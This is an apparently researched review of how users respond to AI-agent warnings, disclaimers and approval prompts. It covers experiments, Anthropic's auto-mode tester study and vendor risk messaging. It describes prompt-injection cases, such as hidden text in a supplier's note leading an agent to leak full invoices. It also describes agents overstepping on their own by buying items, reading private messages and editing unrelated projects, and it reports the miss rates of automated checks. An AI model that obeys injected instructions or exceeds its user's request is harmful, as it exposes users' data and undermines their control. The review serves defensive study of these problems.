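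People with high confidence in their ability to spot problems with AI noticed 8.0% of attacks, about the same as the 8.9% noticed by the rest. People who trusted the agent little during a task noticed 23.2%, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more. But they reported their trust after finishing the task, so noticing an attack, such as a made-up citation, may have caused the distrust.

Finally, a user who notices an attack may still not stop it. The experiment didn't measure whether participants followed the warnings, and both the job and the data they handled were invented.

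### Warnings that raise trust

Some participants trusted AI more after the experiment than before. The increase was most common among people who had missed the attacks, and it was larger with the reminder and the alert than with the disclaimer. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that people read the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

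That is a reasonable inference if the warnings work. People feel safer in a building with smoke detectors, and they usually are. The inference fails when a warning leads to a check that can't find the problem. Suppose an alert makes Dana look through her mailbox after the agent has deleted the evidence. She finds nothing wrong and concludes that her email is safe and that the agent's maker is very careful.

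The evidence for the effect is only suggestive. The people who noticed attacks already trusted AI less before they saw any warning (an average of 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96 in the other group). There was also no control group without a warning, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have risen simply because the agent was useful.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found a similar reaction to disclaimers on written advice. He asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. One respondent said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and that this increased their confidence in it. The ratings are less informative. Respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with one in bold type, a difference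 that could be due to chance. The average of 3.12 for passages without a disclaimer suggests that people could not really answer the question.

Designers sometimes count it as a success when users feel safer. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested an add-on of the same name that hides private information on web pages from a browser agent, and pauses the agent to ask permission when the information is highly sensitive. The laboratory study compared the add-on with two simpler versions, one without notices and one with notices but no controls. The 14 participants felt their privacy was at less risk with the full version, which took no more mental effort to use. But feeling safer is an improvement only to the extent that people are safer. A test of feelings can't establish that, and the add-on detected private information with an average accuracy of only 75.4%.

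### Disclaimers on chatbots

The most familiar warning about AI is the small print saying it can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own wording in a randomised trial with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three patients, each with symptoms that fitted two conditions, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time when the feedback carried a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time when it didn't.

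The result is less certain than the title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing an answer runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without the warning, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. The students also gave the AI's advice only half the weight that people typically give to advice in such experiments, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because each case was ambiguous, changing an answer was not a mistake.

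A larger experiment found some support for disclaimers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people and tested three ways of curbing reliance on AI against a control group. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. For about 100 of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

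| When the advice differed from the person's answer | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switched to correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% |

Bo and colleagues summarise this by dividing the first row by the second. The result, which would be 1 for someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad, rose from 1.17 to 1.62. The improvement was only just statistically significant, and it was one of many outcomes the researchers tested. The reminder didn't significantly improve final scores. It also didn't improve the ratio when the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, where it seemed mainly to make them use both good and bad advice less.

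Such a reminder may be less effective on an agent. Everyone in this experiment had already worked out an answer to compare with the AI's, but Dana has no drafts of her own to compare with the nine replies her agent shows her.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors, including these two trials. It concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one set of experiments it helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Features that made checking easier, such as links to sources, also did better than general warnings.

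In one study in the review, Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI is an unreliable source before showing them false claims written by an AI. The warning lowered participants' trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of those claims. Similarly, a reader could think less of agents after reading a news story about hijacked ones and still approve the next thing her own agent proposes.

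Adding an explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on an AI's answers, whether correct or incorrect. If an approval prompt includes the agent's reasons for an action, those reasons may simply persuade the user to allow it.

### Explaining the consequences before an agent acts

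Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval prompts that avoid this problem by relying on a separate record of the agent's actions. In their main example, an agent prepares accounts for an auditor. The user has said to send "summary totals only", but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

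The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four kinds of prompt. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but connected them in a sentence above the buttons. In the example, the user read that the attachment came from the full invoices and that sending it would pass them to the auditor.

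| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence lowered harmful approvals by about another eight points, but with only 20 people per group, Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it made no difference. Stating the consequence also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of several files, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fullest prompts.

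Unlike the HAT-Lab experiment, this one measured how often people refused harmless requests. They refused 14.2% with the fullest prompt and 8.3% with the simplest. The increase may be due to chance, but it would matter a great deal if it were real, because actual attacks are much rarer than one request in two. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the fullest prompt would stop about 190 more harmless actions than the simplest for each extra harmful action it stopped.

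Good explanations also take more time. If Dana spent 33 seconds instead of five on each of her 40 daily prompts, they would take 22 minutes a day and cost her about $1,840 a year. A good explanation makes each prompt more useful, but it also makes it more important to limit the number of prompts.

In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues had their software use the same record of actions to block an action automatically whenever the record showed a violation or was incomplete. For one agent, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent still completed almost as many harmless tasks. The test used prepared scenarios with clear instructions, and people's instructions are often vaguer than "summary totals only". Where a rule is that clear, blocking the action seems safer than asking a busy person to spot the problem.

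### Approving overreach

The harmful requests in these experiments came from attackers, but an agent can also overstep on its own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

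One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

| | Approve every action | AI review first | Own rules |
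|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of its overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan did not establish why, but people may have assumed that anything that reached them was probably acceptable because they had set the rules. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so feeling in control did not indicate how well they were protected.

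The result has two weaknesses. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Some of the "overreach" may also have been welcome. Almost everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the group with rules still approved 61% of the overreach, compared with 32% in the group that saw every action.

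Comparing the first two groups also gives a small test of the compliance budget, the idea that people have limited patience for security. The second group saw far fewer prompts than the first but didn't refuse more of the overreach. This suggests that fewer prompts won't make people more careful straight away. It doesn't refute the theory, because the session took about 11 minutes and people had little time to run out of patience.

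Supervision can help in other situations. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance into sharing more data than necessary. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and required more mental effort.

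### Practice with simulated attacks

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people could safely experience an attack and learn from it. As evidence, they report that more than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful with agents in future.

This percentage leaves out the people who noticed nothing, who most need the lesson. The others answered immediately after a questionnaire had told them about several attacks, when few would admit to planning to be careless. Many of them may never do what they said they would. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, most people who meant to change a breached password didn't. A proper test of the simulator would randomly assign some people to practise with it and others to an ordinary task, then check weeks later which of them an attack could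 fool.

The closest comparable studies are not encouraging. Lessons given after simulated phishing emails barely reduced clicks among the San Diego hospital staff. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. The training evidently didn't prevent the bad advice from lowering scores. It may have reduced the effect, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained group.

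HAT-Lab might do better than a phishing lesson because its users see an attack from start to finish, including the part an agent normally hides. Dana would learn that a polite email can contain instructions for her agent, which she could never discover from her own inbox. Since she won't open the next such email either, the lesson would be most useful if it led her to switch off a permission that same day.

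### Common findings and missing tests

Although the experiments cover different subjects, their results on what warnings should say are mostly consistent. A general statement that AI can go wrong has little reliable effect, while facts about the particular action or answer in front of people help more, if people can use them. The exception is the reminder on the logic questions, which appeared at the moment of decision and concerned advice that people could judge. In the experiments on agents, people failed to stop a sizeable share of harmful actions even with the best warning tested, so a company can't rely on an approval prompt alone.

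Results conflict on whether a warning needs to interrupt the user. The alert in HAT-Lab did best, but it appeared only when something was suspicious, while the reminder was always there. The alert's advantage might come from the interruption, the timing or both. An experiment could separate the two by showing a non-interrupting notice at the same moments.

None of these experiments varied who delivers the warning. The reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment was written in the first person, as if the chatbot were admitting its own limits, and the other warnings appeared as part of the software. Wash and Cooper found that the messenger changed the effect of phishing training, and it may also change the effect of warnings about agents. A bank or a security researcher might persuade more people to restrict an agent than the company that sells it, or people might trust a company more for warning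 against its own product.

The experiments were also short, and nearly all used simulated accounts. *Safety Nudges* (2026) followed 45 people who saw risk notices during their real conversations with chatbots, but a chatbot can't move money out of a bank account as an agent can. No participant used an agent on their own mailbox long enough to tire of its alerts, or had to decide whether to disconnect an agent they depended on. None of the studies tested a warning given before people set up an agent, when limiting its access is easiest. Researchers could test one by showing new users the same advice from their bank, the agent's maker or an independent expert, and checking a month later which permissions were still on.

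## How people respond to approval prompts in deployed agents

Most records of how people answer approval prompts in real work come from programmers, because they have worked with agents for longer than most people. The largest set concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before changing a file or running a command.

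### How often people say yes

Users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue" and believes that many people click without reading.

Users may well approve requests without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous requests will approve 99.9%, and a user who never looks will approve 100%. Someone who approves 97% refuses about 30 requests in 1,000, and nearly all of those must be harmless actions the person didn't want. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have grown careless or the agent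 may have started making more sensible requests. Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated either figure.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those, so they are evidently willing to push back. But people can reject a plan because they would rather do the job differently, which is less of a reason to reject a single command. The gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands suggests that people think harder about plans, but it doesn't show how many commands they should have refused.

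Users' settings are better evidence of impatience, because they reflect deliberate choices to remove prompts. By June, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

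*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a setup script without showing what it would do. A few reports involved both problems. The collection contains only accidents, so it can't show how often unsupervised work goes wrong.

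### One dangerous command

To find out how people respond to a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one routine approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check that decides on actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The company reported that the check alone stopped 800 commands and people alone stopped six. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

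| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the company had used both the check and human approval, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Human approval would have added very little to the check because people refused only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

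Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Anthropic didn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared. Even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so habituation can't be the only reason they approved them.

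### How much weight the tester study can bear

With this many people, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. A bigger worry is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable may sensibly approve a command that would wreck it. In the research on browser warnings, people took fewer risks with their own bank accounts than with borrowed ones, so real users of Claude Code might refuse more than 13.6%. But deadlines, which the testers may not have felt, could make real users refuse less often.

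The study didn't measure false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In tests that Anthropic described in March, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff. It also missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had really overstepped. The company knew about some of those 52 because an employee had refused them. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It later improved the check, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The August result therefore compares the check with the average person clicking through prompts, and a careful reviewer might do much better.

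Anthropic published the study in the article that announced the check as the new default. In March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* had still called asking for every approval "a safe default". Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the new default, since agents that don't stop to ask can do more work. It reports that business customers who adopted the check complete about 25% more code contributions. It would also lose customers after a serious accident, which gives it a reason to prevent one. But Anthropic designed the comparison, paid for it and chose what to report.

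Anthropic's evidence from real work has similar problems. The company had an AI model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, ten harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 160 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 417.

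No one appears to have independently replicated the tester study. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of the result of a test commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts worked against its newest models with the check on. That result is weak evidence that the check works, because the company's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without it. Yan cites a stress test by other researchers in which automated permission systems missed some overstepping when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

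### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could give more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. These results are more favorable than those of the tester study, as one would expect when people describe their own habits.

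People read some approval prompts more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests all looked alike. Another complained that an agent is hardly faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and a third interviewee said he would read nothing if he had a three-hour deadline. Some of this inattention is a reasonable way to save time, and some is probably habit.

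Being careful about code doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not clearly different from the 67% of everyone else. Reviewing code doesn't make up for careless approvals, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. For any single type of action, the share of developers who often approved without close review was lower, between 21% and 36%.

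Wu and colleagues' most awkward finding for anyone who issues warnings is that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, a check they needed because heavy users might both hear more stories and click more prompts.

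The survey makes it hard to believe that programmers approve prompts blindly because nobody has told them about the danger, but it doesn't show that warnings make people careless. Some respondents may have known about an incident because their own careless habits had caused it. People who tick more boxes on one question also tend to tick more on the next, which alone could make the two answers correlate. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees also said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

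### Permission settings in five agents

Users can only be as careful as the product allows. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots with access to a mailbox, ChatGPT's browser-based agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They opened test accounts, granted each agent a few permissions if there were any to grant, asked it to do tasks under every available setting, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

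The researchers found that the agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or automatic decisions over which the user had little control. The ChatGPT chatbot asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. By contrast, ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking, although the chatbot needed permission to do so.

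Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking even when that setting was on. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic about it on July 2. Users could prevent it only by cutting off the agent's access to the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, and many users would be glad not to be asked. But someone who had chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably believe that nothing could happen without their consent, and would take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the agent had done nothing.

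Claude Cowork had a different gap, in that users who had let it read or delete files in a folder couldn't withdraw that access from within the app. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Codex was clearer in that its automatic review was off unless the user turned it on, though it then covered every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner conclude that asking for approval can create the "appearance" of control while the user's real control shrinks. Their evidence supports this for particular settings in particular products, which change quickly. They could see what the agents did but not their code, and they did not study how users behaved. Microsoft, which sells its own agents, partly funded the work through gifts, and none of the five agents studied was Microsoft's.

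### From programmers to everyone else

A programmer's prompt often contains a line of code, whereas Dana's is about sending an email, so she may well judge hers better than a programmer judges theirs. When people from outside the software industry saw every request in Yan's simulated day, they blocked 60% of the agent's overreach, over four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. But seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and a person who has just refused one dubious request is alert to the next. The testers met one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is much closer to ordinary life. Nobody has yet tested whether people who use agents to run their errands would catch one bad request among weeks of good ones.

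Programmers can also recover from mistakes more easily because they keep old versions of their work and often run agents in a closed-off environment. Salerno and colleagues found that such an environment made 82% of participants more willing to grant permission. An email can't be unsent, and few people can test an agent on a copy of their bank account. Dana may therefore be taking a poor risk when she approves an action that a programmer could reasonably approve.

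Experienced users and newcomers differ most in what they will let an agent access. In that survey, 59% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Consumer agents are built around that access, so the people with the most experience of agents often refuse, before the first prompt appears, a permission that newcomers grant during setup. The practitioners were thinking of agents they use for programming, which seldom need email access, so their answers can't be read as opinions of Muse. Still, ruling out whole categories of data protects them even when they approve every prompt without reading it.

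On October 22, Anthropic announced that its automated check would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. This extended the check beyond programming to apps such as Claude Cowork, which Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes as bringing the abilities of Claude Code to "knowledge work beyond coding" on computers, the web and phones. Anthropic added the news to the top of its August article and noted that the article's data was "specifically for Claude Code". It said it had tested the check before extending it, but it published no comparable study of people approving emails or purchases.

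The change alters the default but does not eliminate approval prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code users can still switch to manual approval. Anthropic also says that the browser extension requires the user's approval for every action on some websites. But most people keep the default settings, so someone who starts using one of these apps in December 2026 may never be asked for approval.

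### Fewer, weightier decisions

The best argument for removing most prompts is that people who tire of approving every command often stop reviewing them at all. A quarter of Claude Code sessions began with approvals switched off, and an automated check that stops most dangerous commands is plainly better than no review. Even when people do answer prompts, the tester study suggests that 1,053 interruptions led to only six refusals beyond the commands the automated check had already stopped.

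Frequent prompts also defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that constant requests are incompatible with automation, and propose software that learns to decide as its user would. They asked 205 people online which data they would let an assistant share in various situations, and their model predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. At that rate, if Dana's agent needed 40 decisions a day, about six would be wrong, though some of those would be needless refusals rather than unwanted sharing.

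Real approvals can mislead a system of this kind if it learns from them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a settled preference. Software that treats 40 hurried clicks as considered decisions would keep repeating Dana's carelessness.

A better approach is to ask less often but about more important things, since fewer prompts alone didn't lead people in Yan's study to refuse more overreach. Of the 203 developers, 65% wanted an agent to stop for changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% for ambiguous instructions. For an agent that handles email, the equivalent might be a first message to a stranger, an attachment that contains financial records, or an ambiguous request. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts say whether an action can be undone, and warn more strongly when it can't. For reversible actions, Yan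 suggests that the agent go ahead unless the user cancels during a short countdown.

### What disappears with the prompt

An approval prompt may be the only warning that many users see, and it shows them what their agent can do. A person who reads "Send your address to this buyer?" learns that the agent can share her address, whether or not she approves, and might then change a setting. She doesn't learn this if an automated check handles the request silently. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found individual permission messages easy to follow but, after bypassing them, no longer knew what the agent was doing.

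A check is also better at judging danger than at judging what a user wants. The same researchers interviewed a programmer who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. The agent broke no rule, and its changes may not have looked dangerous. The man whose address Muse gave away had a similar complaint. Many sales involve sharing an address with the buyer, and only he knew that he didn't want his shared in this one. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests how often people disagree with an agent for reasons unrelated to safety.

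If millions of people rely on one check, it can also make the same mistake for all of them at once, with fewer people watching. When people review actions themselves, they make different mistakes, and somebody may notice a new problem and tell others. This is a reason to keep some human attention in the system, though it would be a stronger one if people reviewed actions more carefully. The prompts can't have given testers much warning, since 86% of testers clicked through them.

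We don't yet know whether people learn anything lasting from approval prompts. The studies count refusals, and none followed users to see whether the prompts they read in the first week led them to restrict the agent later. A company could test this by giving some new customers manual approval for their first few days and others the automated check from the start, then comparing their permissions and accidents after three months. If people do learn from early prompts, it would make sense to show more of them at the beginning, when attention is highest, and gradually replace them with the automated check.

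A record of everything the check approved could replace some of the lost information, and 58% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted one. But such a record is a passive warning that arrives after the agent has acted. Even among the developers Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed, whose work involves reading logs, only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do.

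## What agent companies tell their users about risk

As approval prompts become rarer, users depend more on what agent companies tell them in launch announcements, settings screens and help pages. Companies name the dangers in these documents, but many of the documents are also meant to sell the agent. Companies often leave users to decide whether a risk is acceptable without telling them how large it is.

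### Launch announcements

Near the top of *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promises users that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before important actions and users can interrupt it. More than a thousand words later, after the benchmark results, OpenAI explains that text hidden in a web page could trick the agent into sharing private data or taking a harmful action on a site where the user is logged in. It says that its protections greatly reduce the danger, but that the agent's wider abilities and larger audience make the overall risk higher. It advises users to "weigh these tradeoffs" and disconnect apps that a task doesn't need.

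OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter on launch day. According to The Decoder, he called the agent experimental, advised against using it for high-risk or private matters and admitted that attackers might trick it in ways OpenAI couldn't predict. The top of the announcement gave a very different impression. Privacy International questioned the promise of control, asking what would happen to the data of the user's family and employer.

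OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warns clearly, near the end, that hidden instructions could lead the browser's agent to steal data from sites where the user is logged in, and that OpenAI's safeguards "will not stop every attack". It recommends monitoring the agent and using "logged-out mode", in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. But the setup instructions, much higher up, invite new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Users who follow these instructions as they read will have imported that data before they reach the warning.

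OpenAI asked Atlas users to keep watch on the agent, but it had also trained the model to resist attacks and blocked the agent from running code or downloading files in the browser. Willison, the software developer who later questioned Anthropic's test results, was therefore a little unfair when he wrote that the main defence in Atlas seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" the agent at all times.

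By September 2026 the sales pitch was more confident. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as "built to handle everything" and has a section headed "You're always in control". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes a keynote speech in which Altman compared a Dot to a helper that "always has your back". OpenAI's companion post, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), covers protections such as custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

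On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching an increase in an internet bill and requesting a refund on a television. Dots also became able to sign in to websites with saved passwords that day. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), from a security news site, points out that the user approves the sign-in once and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The phrase "always in control" overstates the user's control under that arrangement. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

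### Notices on the settings screen

Some OpenAI products show a warning while the user can still decline. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, an orange shield marks features with risks that the industry's defences don't yet fully address, most often prompt injection. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the label appears on the screen where a developer grants the agent web access, with an explanation of what will change and when the access is appropriate.

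This warning is well placed, and the feature stays off unless the user chooses it. But the label also weakens users' legal position if the harm it warns of happens. OpenAI offers labelled features without the "standard representations and warranties" it makes for its other services, and a warranty is a promise about a product that a customer may be able to enforce. OpenAI also tells users to turn these features on only if they understand and accept the additional risk, and it decides when that risk is low enough to remove the label.

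OpenAI also offers a stronger safeguard, Lockdown Mode, which switches off or restricts tools that an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. For example, it limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI says hidden instructions can still reach the model in this mode, which works by limiting what data can leave. Unlike most safety advice, the mode doesn't depend on the user recognising an attack. Yet OpenAI describes it as "not necessary for most users". That may be right, given how much of the product it disables, but it leaves people to choose between full access and a mode that OpenAI says most of them don't need.

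The table compares the warnings for four agents. The entry for Muse refers to Meta's launch announcement.

| Agent | Risk named | Where | What users should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Leaked data, harmful actions on logged-in sites | Launch post, below the benchmark results | Disconnect apps they don't need |
| Atlas | Stolen data, unintended actions | Launch post, near the end | Use logged-out mode and monitor the agent |
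| Codex with web access | Prompt injection | Settings screen | Turn it on only if comfortable with the risk |
| Muse | Mostly implied by the protections | Launch post | Choose which apps to connect and whether the agent may send email |

In every case the user makes the final decision about access. Only the Codex notice appears where the user makes it.

### Can a user follow OpenAI's advice?

OpenAI has rewritten its page on prompt injection since November 2025. The first tip on the current version is to "limit an agent's access to only the data it needs to complete a task". OpenAI adds that its guidance "may not prevent every prompt injection" but makes attacks harder. Both statements are true, but it is hard to see how Dana should act on them.

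She would first have to know which data her task needs. That is easy for holiday research, because the agent doesn't need her accounts at all. But when she asks it to answer the messages that came in overnight, she can't know until it has opened them. One client may want an invoice and another a contract from two years ago.

Even if Dana followed the tip perfectly, the attack could still work. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Dana's agent needs all three because it has to read strangers' messages, look things up in her mailbox and send replies. Even the minimum access it needs for her task is therefore enough for the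 attack.

The tip's one example doesn't help her either, because in late November 2026 OpenAI's page still recommended logged-out mode in Atlas for holiday research, although the company had scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9. The article from Xcelcor, a small news site, would be more useful to a reader in a hurry because it names the menus to use in the current product, including those for the Dot's browser and its saved passwords.

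When Atlas came out, Willison quoted advice from OpenAI's security chief, who recommended logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". This advice has a similar gap, because anyone can email Dana even though she trusts her email provider.

The tip about instructions is more useful. In Fortune (2025), OpenAI says vague requests such as "take whatever action is needed" make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent than specific ones do. Dana could write "Answer the overnight messages from my three clients, and don't attach anything." That takes a few seconds, though she would have to deal with other messages herself. It also relies on the model following her instructions over the attacker's, which prompt injection undermines. Eriksen, a security expert interviewed in the same article, blamed the design of AI browsers, which let the content of a page shape what the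 software does.

The admission that the tips may not stop every attack would be accurate whether attacks succeeded one time in five or one time in a million, so users can't use it to weigh a trade-off. Companies measure how often attacks succeed, as Anthropic has for its newest models. A test result isn't the same as the risk to a particular user's mailbox, but it would at least let users compare products, or this year's version with last year's.

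A better tip could draw on the Frontier Model Forum's suggestions, which include letting an agent process email only from trusted senders or send it only to approved recipients. The warning might read: "A stranger's email could trick your agent into sending out your private files. Allow it to write only to people in your contacts?" A button underneath would let Dana follow the advice in two seconds. The company would first have to build the setting, which is harder than writing the warning.

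### Who is responsible

The 2025 version of OpenAI's page has a paragraph headed "Let users decide", in which OpenAI promises to explain what data a connected app may expose so that users can make informed decisions. This approach is defensible because OpenAI can't know how sensitive a mailbox is or how much its owner values the help, and adults may take risks with their own data. The Decoder was more critical, concluding from Altman's launch-day warning that responsibility would fall on users if something went wrong.

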